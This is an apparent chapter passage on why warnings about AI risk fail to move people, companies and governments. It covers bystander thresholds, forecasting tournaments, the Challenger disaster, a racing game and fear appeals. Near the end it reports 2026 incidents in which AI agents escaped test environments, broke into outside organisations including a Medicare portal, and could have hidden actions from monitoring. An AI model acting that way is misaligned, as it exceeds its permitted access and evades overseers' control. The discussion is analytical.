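Grace doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rings, but the participant surrounded by actors stays in the room. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where witnesses said some diners had wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks that when people do leave, it is often because the alarm woke them, the noise is unbearable, or a school or landlord will make trouble if they stay. Her evidence is anecdotal and includes a collection of tweets, but it is enough to show that a loud public signal does not reliably get a group to act.

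She also thinks people seldom need such a signal. One person asks whether anyone else smells something, another says yes, and a third gets up to look. If nobody laughs it off, each can show a little more worry than the last. Grace argues that societies respond to many risks in the same piecemeal way. Concern about recombinant DNA, for example, started with a few people worried about particular experiments and grew until scientists met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions, which some colleagues opposed to the end.

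On this view, shame may slow public action without stopping it, and a person who notices this should become somewhat more concerned herself. Grace thinks it would be a mistake to leap into action merely because no alarm will ever sound, since no alarm would sound for a nonexistent danger either.

It is also unclear whether the group or the lone person is making the mistake. The smoke in the laboratory was harmless, so the students who sat still happened to be right. Three people who each doubt that the smoke is dangerous have more information between them than one person who does. Someone alone may be too jumpy, and company may correct that. Grace takes this possibility seriously, but guesses that people are under somewhat more pressure to hide fear than to show it.

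People also hide things other than fear from a group. Grace expects she would find it just as hard to leave a silent room if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window, and she finds it hard to wear a cape in public. She calls people "groupstruck" when being watched stops them from doing what they otherwise would. If she is right, people who stay quiet about AI may be trying to avoid attention, or to avoid implying that everyone else is wrong, and reassuring them that fear is normal would not help much.

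Grace's account suggests some remedies. People can discuss a worry in pairs before they raise it in front of a room, or point to something outside their own judgement, such as a survey of experts. They can also set rules in advance. A university official who writes a fire policy months ahead does not look frightened, and neither do the students who obey it. An AI company could similarly agree beforehand on a measurable result that would halt a project, and give someone the authority to halt it. People build fire alarms, and Grace sees no reason in principle why they could not build one for AI.

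The disagreement is narrow, since Yudkowsky could be right that no single event will settle the matter and Grace could be right that concern can spread anyway. The years since 2021 fit both claims. Grace says this gradual process is not obviously up to the challenge, and she expects it to lead to action on AI too late. Yudkowsky's premise about embarrassment has held up least well. Large majorities tell pollsters that they are worried, so fear of looking foolish probably no longer silences most of the public, although it is easier to admit worry to a pollster than to one's boss.

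The forum post *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* describes around 100 people who worried about AI before it was common to do so. Many had met with silence or ridicule when they raised the alarm, and at least 30 had given up on mainstream institutions. The post advises them to try the same arguments again, since the case becomes easier to make as AI improves. One commenter replied that institutions may adopt the general worry because it has become respectable, but still reason badly about the parts of the problem that are not yet respectable.

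### How one person can decide what a crowd does

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a crowd can stay passive even when nearly everyone in it is willing to act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* he imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he will join. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99.

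The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, which makes two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Suppose instead that the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in and the riot ends there. A newspaper would probably describe a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

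In general, if r is the share of people already acting, the share acting in the next round is F(r), the share whose threshold is at or below r. The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped spread of thresholds around an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is just below 12.2, about six people end up rioting. Nearly everyone riots when it is slightly above 12.2, even though the average person is no more willing to riot than before.

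A dozen engineers at an AI company might all think their employer is moving too fast, and each might be willing to say so if two others did first. So none of them speaks, and a new colleague concludes that nobody is worried. Any of them could end the silence by finding one ally in private and speaking up together. An open letter, like the one from employees in July 2026, can also help by showing people how many others have already signed.

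Granovetter's model takes thresholds as fixed and counts only those who act, so it leaves out an important part of the smoke experiment, the apparent effect of calm people. Most of the students who were alone acted with nobody ahead of them, which means their threshold was 0. Beside two calm actors, nine in ten students did nothing, which suggests that the actors' calm raised the students' thresholds. Thresholds are also hard to measure beforehand, so the model is better at explaining why a crowd surprised people than at predicting what it will do.

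We can infer little from a lack of protest about how many people are privately convinced, and a sudden wave of protest is little evidence of whether they are right. The panic over Alar on apples, for example, also spread from person to person.

### Reasons to stay calm after a good argument

Someone can doubt the AI risk argument without being able to say what is wrong with it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended this kind of doubt in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around collisions and near misses between planets, and found him convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Since he was evidently a poor judge of such arguments, he decided to ignore how persuasive they seemed and trust the experts.

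This is a sensible policy for anyone who can be talked into false conclusions, which is nearly everyone outside their own field. If a skilled advocate could make either side sound right, being persuaded is weak evidence. But Alexander meant the policy for subjects where experts largely agree and the persuasive outsider is usually a crank. On AI, some of the most eminent researchers are giving the warning. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on this subject enough to have co-written *AI 2027*. If people applied the policy to every subject, they would also be unable to recognise any new danger until the experts agreed about it.

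Failed predictions of disaster are another reason for doubt. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. People who have seen several such predictions fail may reasonably stop changing their plans for the next one, and false alarms can also damage the credibility of those who raise them.

But every prediction of human extinction on record is bound to have failed, however great the danger was, because nobody would be here to count one that had come true. Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer sample, and some came true while others didn't. Epidemiologists, for example, warned for years about a pandemic before COVID-19 arrived. The track record therefore justifies suspicion of doomsayers in general, but nobody can use it to identify which warning is the exception.

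AI researchers disagree about the risk. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023), Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They argue that one species has driven another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. To compete with people for resources, an AI would have to do without human workers, which would require fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. To hunt people, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. To ruin the environment, it would need vastly more infrastructure than it has today. They say people would see each of these developments coming and could intervene at these "checkpoints", and conclude that extinction by AI should not be a global priority yet.

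Their argument works only if people recognise a checkpoint when they reach it and agree to stop there. Yudkowsky's essay directly challenges that assumption. By the time factories run themselves, many companies will depend on them, and each further step will look small. An AI could also persuade people to build what it needs. Richards and colleagues consider this possibility and recommend training people to resist manipulation, as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. This is good advice, but it may not be enough against a system much cleverer than the people it targets.

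Richards and colleagues also compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad, however unlikely. They add that societies spend little on asteroid defence because an impact is so improbable. Whether these comparisons hold depends on how likely extinction from AI is. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that can do everything people can. That is 50,000 times higher. The 5% is only a guess, whereas astronomers can count asteroids, but a person who accepts anything close to it isn't making Pascal's wager, because the risk she is worried about is not remote.

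Some people distrust the warnings because of who gives them. A company head who says his product might end the world is also saying it is extremely powerful, and he may get to help write the rules. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this complaint as part of a longer argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They find no evidence that such talk caused the rush of investment in AI. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also point out that many academics and others with no stake in AI companies signed the best-known statement on extinction risk.

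People on every side of this debate have interests at stake. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which would lose money under tight restrictions. This doesn't show that either is wrong, but it gives an outsider good reason to rely less on anyone's say-so, including that of people who find nothing to worry about. If she distrusts only those who give warnings, she will end up calmer than the evidence justifies.

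Finally, some people may think there is nothing useful to do yet. Yudkowsky answers with an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would arrive in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. Anyone who calmly said that nothing could be done yet would need to explain what should be done later, and when. Yudkowsky suspects that many who say "later" have never spent two hours looking for something to do now. He recommends that AI researchers who plan to work on safety one day write down their best current safety scheme every six months, so that putting it off does not become a habit.

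This is a fair challenge to an AI researcher but much less fair to the nurse. The students in the smoke-filled room could get help by walking down the corridor. She would have to influence companies and governments that do not know she exists, so it is reasonable for her to spend her evening on something else. But she would be mistaken to conclude that the argument is wrong because she can do nothing about the danger.

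### When sceptics and worried experts argued it out

If persuasive arguments and careful discussion were enough, people who spent weeks on AI risk together should end up closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has tested this twice.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, 169 people estimated the chance of various catastrophes. Of these, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive explanations. Months of argument brought the two groups hardly any closer. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that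 AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

One possible reason was that the participants had many subjects to cover and had not engaged deeply with AI. So in 2023 the institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of discussion about AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%.

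The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the groups. The groups largely agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, and each could describe the other's arguments. They disagreed about how quickly AI would transform the world after that, how likely it was to acquire harmful aims, and how well people would respond. A disagreement about the burden of proof underlay these differences. The sceptics started from the fact that humanity has survived everything so far, and wanted strong evidence before moving far from that starting point. The worried group thought humanity's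 record would be a poor guide once people created something more intelligent than themselves.

The two groups were closer when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. So most of the sceptics did not dismiss the danger, but many expected it to come more slowly, which would leave time to notice and respond.

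These results count against the idea that sceptics are calm only because they have not heard the argument or are afraid of looking foolish. The sceptics in this study had heard it at length from people paid to make it well. But the study had few participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so it cannot show how a typical person would respond. It also does not support treating the risk as zero. If both groups are trusted equally, the arithmetic mean of their final estimates is about 10%, and the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1.5%.

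The estimates predate most of the recent progress in AI, and the institute has since checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. In 2025 it reported that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median superforecaster had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. It happened in July 2025. The experts, who were more worried about extinction, came closer on this question. But across all the short-term questions, participants who forecast more accurately did not hold systematically different views on extinction, so an outsider can learn little from their record about whom to believe.

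## Why organisations carry on after a warning

People inside an organisation often know more about a danger than outsiders do, and some may be badly worried, yet the organisation carries on. Researchers have studied how this happened at a space agency, in airline security and in ordinary offices. They mostly started after something had gone wrong, when it was clear which warnings had deserved attention, so their accounts tend to make the warnings look more obvious than they were at the time.

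### How engineers got used to a fault

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. NASA had been finding damaged O-rings after shuttle flights for years. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected to launching in such cold weather.

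After the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986, a presidential commission blamed managers who knew the launch was risky and went ahead to keep to their schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recalls that she believed this too when she began studying the accident. She then examined the three most controversial of the supposed rule violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She came to see the disaster as a mistake that had developed over nearly a decade.

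When engineers found a damaged O-ring after a shuttle flight, they treated it as a possible sign of danger, analysed the damage and decided that the risk was acceptable. The next flight came back safely, so the decision became a precedent for flying with that much damage, and they judged later and worse damage against the new standard. They also made repairs, including a heat-resistant putty, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains. Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept warning signs as normal because no disaster followed the earlier ones.

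NASA's budget and schedule kept the process going. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because NASA lost money when a booster sank, whereas damaged O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". Doubts also dropped out as information moved up the safety review. Engineers at the lowest level argued all day over thick packages of charts, but officials at the top got two pages and ten minutes. In 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of "catastrophe", but the word had lost its force because NASA used it as an official category for the failure of more than 700 shuttle parts.

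The engineers who opposed the launch had written the analyses used to justify accepting earlier damage. If Vaughan is right, putting more conscientious people in charge would not have been enough to prevent the mistake, because conscientious people had helped to make it.

Boisjoly, who had objected most strongly to the launch, told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since some engineers did resist that night, so NASA's culture did not determine what everyone thought. Vaughan's account is better at explaining why they lost the argument. It also rests on a single accident, and NASA flew with accepted flaws in many other parts of the shuttle, most of which never destroyed a shuttle. In a new preface to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), Vaughan discusses the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, which she attributes to a similar decision-making process. Columbia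 is a useful second case because she had described the pattern seven years before it recurred.

### Known dangers that were nobody's job

NASA's engineers had talked themselves out of their worry. Leaders can also keep putting off action on a danger they still believe is serious. The business scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call the result a predictable surprise, a disaster that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders had all the information they needed to foresee it.

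Their main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bazerman (2006), in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, lists what the American government already knew. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. In 1994 hijackers had tried to fly an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower, and in 1995 the government learned of a plot to hijack eleven American airliners at once. Official reports had described poor airport screening. Bazerman says that sealing every cockpit door would have cost about $1 billion and prevented the attacks.

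Several agencies, the White House and Congress each had some of the information, but no one person was responsible for preventing such an attack. This is diffusion of responsibility again, here caused by the way the government was organised. Officials could do their own jobs properly without reducing the danger. They also had little incentive to take precautions, because voters notice the burden of a precaution and rarely thank anyone for preventing a disaster.

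Leaders may also prefer not to look. Harvard Gazette's *Seeing what leaders miss* (2014) gives an example from Bazerman's own experience. He was about to testify for the government in a huge lawsuit against the tobacco industry when he felt pressed to weaken his written testimony. He found this odd, but he was busy and unsure whether anything was improper, so he let it pass. Six weeks later he read that another expert had complained of the same pressure, and he realised that it might have been witness tampering.

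Predictable surprises are much easier to identify afterwards. A list of the warnings that preceded an attack leaves out the warnings about attacks that never came, and officials had to choose among all of them. Bazerman accepts that nobody could have known the date or the targets, but argues that the weakness in airline security needed fixing anyway. That is fair for a cheap fix like stronger cockpit doors. But he reserves the term for cases where there is little doubt that a large disaster is coming, and informed people disagree too widely about AI extinction for it to qualify. AI agents breaking out of their test environments came much closer to fitting the definition after this happened in July 2026.

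### What employees keep from their managers

Sometimes an organisation's leaders have not heard the warning. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that employees in many organisations withhold what they know about problems because they expect speaking up to be dangerous, useless or both.

*Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the paper, traces this mainly to managers who feel threatened by bad news, especially from subordinates, and who assume that employees are self-interested. Such managers seldom ask for criticism and show annoyance when they get it. Employees then work out together what is safe to say. If a colleague disagrees with the boss and later misses a promotion, others say the disagreement was the reason, whether or not it was. The managers hear no complaints and assume that employees agree with them.

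Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) use Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, as an example in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. They interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries and found that silence was very common, at 85%, according to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. *Sounds of Silence* gives the same percentage for working business students who had at some time felt unable to raise a concern. Having felt this once is a low bar, and 40 people is a small sample. A survey of 845 line managers is stronger evidence, because only 29% of the first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

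Even at NASA, where Boisjoly and others did object, one engineer later told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but that he was "not of that grade structure". Silence explains less about why the leading AI companies carry on. Employees signed an open letter in July 2026, and some of the companies' heads have described the danger in public. Employees may well keep quiet about particular faults, but their bosses must know about the general worry.

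### Falling back on habit

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that organisations tend to become less flexible under threat. People take in less information, and power moves to a few people at the top. The organisation then does what it already knows how to do, which works if the threat is familiar but may be disastrous if it is new.

They based this on a review of earlier studies, many of them about individuals under stress, rather than new data. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied the theory to a large technology firm that was cutting staff, and found that conditions for creative work got worse during the cuts and recovered somewhat afterwards. This fits the theory, although staff who fear for their jobs have other reasons to stop proposing ideas. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades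 of research and concluded that the theory had become popular without developing much. Researchers still need to establish which kinds of threat make organisations rigid, and under what conditions.

This is a serious gap when applying the theory to AI. If a company's main habit is building better models quickly, the theory suggests that it will respond to the threat of a competitor's new model by building faster. An accident with its own model is also a threat, but the company might respond with its usual engineering fixes or stop work altogether. The theory fits both responses, so it is little help in predicting which will happen.

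### A race that neither company wants

An organisation may avoid every failure described so far and still carry on, because stopping alone would make it worse off. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $20 billion. If they develop AI at the same speed, they get $10 billion each. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets $16 billion and the other gets $4 billion.

Racing is also dangerous. Suppose that each company that races adds three percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $100 billion. Each racer then lowers each company's expected return by $3 billion. If only A races, for example, A can expect $13 billion (16 − 3) and B can expect $1 billion (4 − 3). The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

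| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 13 |
| **A races** | A 13, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

Both companies do better if they both slow down (10 each) than if they both race (4 each). But A does better by racing whether B slows down (13 instead of 10) or races (4 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is reckless or doubts the danger.

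A better argument about risk can frighten both boards more without changing what they do. Let d be the expected loss, in billions of dollars, that a company brings on itself by racing. Racing always wins it an extra $6 billion of the market, so it comes out ahead by 6 − d. Suppose researchers convince both boards that each racer adds five points of risk instead of three. Racing together is now worth nothing to either company, but each still does $1 billion better by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does, so both still race. A company slows down alone only when d rises above 6. Because d leaves out harm to other people, laws that make companies pay for that harm would raise it.

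Suppose next that each company can immediately check whether the other has slowed down. A can then say that it will go slowly for as long as B does. The numbers in the table stay the same, but B can no longer hope to get 13 by racing unnoticed. A will start racing as soon as B does, so B is choosing between 10 if both go slowly and 4 if both race.

Checks are slower and less reliable in practice, so an agreement may need a penalty. If the chance of catching a racer is p and the fine is f, racing stops paying once p × f is greater than $3 billion. A fine of $5 billion is enough if inspectors would catch 90% of cheats, since the expected fine is $4.5 billion, but not if they would catch 30%. No fine is large enough without inspection, and inspection without a penalty works only if the other company is ready to retaliate.

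The figures are invented, and real competition is more complicated. A third company, perhaps in another country, could ignore the agreement and take the market. Executives who think the danger is imaginary don't face this dilemma, and one who expects to win outright may not want both companies to slow down. But the example shows why a company head can sincerely warn about a race and still take part in it.

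### How governments ration attention

A government could impose the inspections and fines, but politicians can deal with only a few problems at a time. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He wrote in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that for a government to take up an issue, people have to see a condition as a problem, someone has to have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood has to favour it. Kingdon thought these three things develop largely separately. When they come together, a policy window opens, and people who have often spent years promoting a proposal try to get it adopted before the window closes.

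A disaster can create an opportunity to change policy. Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or plainly could have been), that hits a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn about at practically the same time. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law that had been stuck for more than a decade. Hurricanes did great damage but changed policy less than earthquakes did, partly because an organised community of experts pressed for new measures on earthquakes. The American government's response to 11 September also fits the pattern, since, as Bazerman points out, the country created an Office of Homeland Security only after the attacks.

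Governments do not need to understand a technology in detail to regulate it. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Congress regulated railways, electricity and nuclear power because the harms were easy to see, there were central points to control, and expert agencies could do the detailed work. It did much less about internet platforms and financial derivatives, whose harms were spread out and slow to appear. These five cases were picked to make a point, but the later history of derivatives supports it. Congress tightened the rules in 2010, after the financial crisis had made the harm obvious. The most advanced AI comes from a handful of companies, which gives a regulator somewhere to start, but its harm is harder to see.

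### What moved the decisions of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. No accident had prompted the change, and the condition about a lead largely explains it. The old pledge was a promise to slow down whatever the other company did, which in the table means accepting a payoff of 1. The new policy keeps that promise only when slowing down would do little to weaken the company's position. One defence is that a lone pause may just hand the lead to somebody less careful. But the pledge now lapses when the race is closest, which is when safeguards are most likely to suffer. Argument did play a part in this decision, but it was the argument about competition, and it pushed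 the company towards carrying on.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then suspended some work. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

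These pauses are consistent with the table, even though each company slowed down with no agreement in place. The incidents had raised d for the companies concerned, which now had break-ins to investigate and angry outsiders to deal with, and a pause of a few weeks gives up much less of the market than slowing down for good. The case for containing AI agents had been around for years before the break-ins, which suggests that the incidents were the main cause of the pauses. Separating the effect of the incidents from that of liability and outside pressure is much harder, because a break-in at another company also brings the threat of lawsuits and bad publicity.

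OpenAI's next pause is better documented. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. According to OpenAI's explanation in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and monitoring, and resumed training on 1 October. Its actions during those 11 days suggest that the incident influenced it much more than any general argument about AI risk had. It treated the incident as a security problem and resumed training once it had fixed the flaws it could find. Making sure that a very capable model has the right aims would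 be a different and much longer task.

The sequence of anomaly, analysis, repair and resumption looks uncomfortably like NASA's. But NASA kept flying while it studied its O-rings, whereas OpenAI stopped and looked for faults that had not yet caused trouble. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but harder routes may remain. It will be easier to tell whether deviance is becoming normal at OpenAI after the next escape. If the company responds to a similar one with a shorter pause or none, Vaughan's description will fit well.

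Outsiders have begun to check some of this. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

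OpenAI was slower to tell the people affected. It learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company began a broad review of what its models had been doing, and it has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. The dates alone don't show the reason for the delay. Some delay is understandable with that many cases to sort out, but it may also be that telling outsiders was nobody's job, or that lawyers wanted to be sure of the facts first, since fear of liability can delay a disclosure as well as prompt one.

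On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The incidents had probably helped to put the subject on the president's agenda, but they were weak focusing events by Birkland's definition. No one died, there was little for television to show, and in the Medicare case the company knew weeks or days before the government did. Kingdon's account helps to explain why the result was so mild. The problem was recognised and binding rules had been proposed, but the president did not want them. The Associated Press reported that on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. An auditor may well catch a company that breaks the accord, but the company would risk only its reputation because there is no legal penalty.

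## When fear leads to action and when to avoidance

An AI company that has had a scare can stop a training run and fix the fault, but a frightened member of the public can do nothing comparable. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how warnings affect people in that position, and whether a warning can make them less willing to act.

### Fear, anxiety, dread and anger

A nurse who sees smoke coming under a ward door feels fear. The danger is definite and close, and her body gets ready to escape it. If she catches only a faint smell of burning and cannot find the source, she feels anxiety, which is a response to a less definite threat and makes people watchful. People feel dread while they wait for something bad that they expect and cannot prevent, such as a painful operation, though Slovic used the word more broadly in his hazard ratings. If the nurse learns that a manager locked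 the fire exit, she feels anger because she has somebody to blame.

Fear and anger can have opposite effects on how people judge risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted some Americans to dwell on their fear and others on their anger. The fearful group gave higher estimates of various risks than the angry group did.

The AI risk argument describes a danger with no agreed date or place, so it seems more likely to cause anxiety or dread than fear in the strict sense. Experimenters have rarely separated these emotions. Most of them study fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat to make people act against it, and compare more and less frightening versions. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 248 samples and found that researchers had measured fear directly in only 71. The evidence therefore shows the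 effects of frightening messages, and researchers have mostly had to guess how much of the effect came from fear itself.

### Frightening talks about teeth

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave pupils at an American high school one of three illustrated talks on dental hygiene. The mildest focused on cavities, while the most frightening showed diseased mouths and warned of cancer and blindness. The most frightening talk worried the pupils most, but a week later the net share who said they were following the advice better than before was 8%, compared with 22% after the middle talk and 36% after the mildest.

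Janis and Feshbach thought the pupils had defended themselves against the fear. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defences they identified: not paying attention, turning against the speaker, and avoiding the subject by forgetting it or playing down the threat. But the pupils may not have believed that bad brushing could blind them, and the experiment could not separate disbelief from avoidance.

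Researchers usually report such effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Here a minus sign means that the more frightening message did worse. In a 1954 paper, Janis and Feshbach separated the more anxious pupils from the less anxious. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, d was −0.68 for the more anxious pupils and −0.14 for the less anxious.

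Janis later proposed that fear works like an inverted U, motivating people more as it increases until, beyond some point, they start to avoid the message. A proper test needs at least three levels of fear in the same experiment, because researchers may define "high" and "moderate" differently. When Tannenbaum and colleagues looked only at experiments of that kind, they found no support for the idea that high fear works worse than moderate fear, and only partial support for the idea that it works better. The famous dental result is a poor guide to the usual effect of frightening messages.

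### Tetanus shots and a campus map

Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones (1965) gave Yale students either a more or a less frightening pamphlet about tetanus. Some students also received the times when they could get a shot and a campus map with the health centre marked, and were asked to find a convenient time in their weekly schedule. Among students who still needed a shot, 8 of the 29 who received this help got one, compared with 1 of the 30 who didn't.

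The frightening version improved attitudes and intentions, with a d of 0.60 among these 59 students, but it did not clearly get more of them to go to the health centre. Some fear still seems to have been necessary, because nobody went in a comparison group that received the plan without a frightening pamphlet. Only nine students got a shot, so the exact percentages mean little. The students probably already knew where the health centre was, but the plan gave them a time and a route, which turned a vague intention into something they could do on a particular afternoon.

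Researchers still seldom check whether frightened people act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in vaccination rates.

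### Rogers and the two kinds of efficacy

Ronald Rogers tried to work out which parts of a frightening message do the persuading. His protection motivation theory of 1975 started with three beliefs, which he multiplied together:

motivation = severity × vulnerability × response efficacy

Severity is how bad the harm would be, vulnerability is how likely it is to affect oneself, and response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would prevent it. The three are multiplied, so if any of them is zero, so is the motivation. The Minnesota truck driver who sees nothing he can do about AI would score zero on response efficacy, and no description of the danger, however alarming, would motivate him.

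The multiplication did not hold up well in experiments, and Rogers replaced it in 1983. In his new version, people appraise the threat by adding its severity to their vulnerability, then subtracting the rewards of carrying on as before. They appraise their ability to cope by adding response efficacy to self-efficacy, the belief that they can carry out the action, then subtracting the drawbacks of acting. A smoker may be certain that she cannot quit, even if she is also certain that quitting would save her life.

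When a danger is shared, a person also needs collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed. This belief matters little for a tetanus shot, which protects the student who gets it whether or not anyone else gets one.

### Witte's model, step by step

In 1992 Kim Witte combined Rogers's beliefs with an older suggestion by Leventhal, that frightened people try to control either the danger or their own fear. She called the result the extended parallel process model. It runs as follows:

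1. A person judges the threat, asking how bad it is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor or remote, she ignores the message and the process ends.
2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and looks for a response.
3. She judges efficacy, asking whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out.
4. If her sense of efficacy is stronger than her sense of threat, she controls the danger by doing what the message recommends.
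5. If the threat seems greater than anything she could do about it, she controls the fear instead. She may avoid the subject, decide that the warning is exaggerated, or resent the person who gave it.

*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives an example of fear control in which a driver sees a frightening advertisement, doubts that he can stop texting at the wheel, and persuades himself that he can text safely. He feels better but drives as dangerously as before.

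The model predicts that once the threat outweighs efficacy, a more frightening message will make people less likely to act. Rogers's 1975 formula predicts only that a message without efficacy will have no effect.

Witte's model is hard to test, however, because threat and efficacy have no common unit, so nobody can say beforehand how much of one will outweigh the other. If a terrifying message works, a defender of the model can say that efficacy must have been high enough, and if it fails, that efficacy must have been too low. The model is more useful for comparing two messages that describe the same threat and differ only in what they say people can do about it.

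### Two messages about AI

Suppose the nurse sees a poster saying "AI may kill everyone". If she thinks the chance is tiny or the date far off, she stops at the first step. If the poster frightens her, she looks to it for something she can do and finds nothing. She may then decide that the people behind it are cranks, or deliberately skip the next article about AI.

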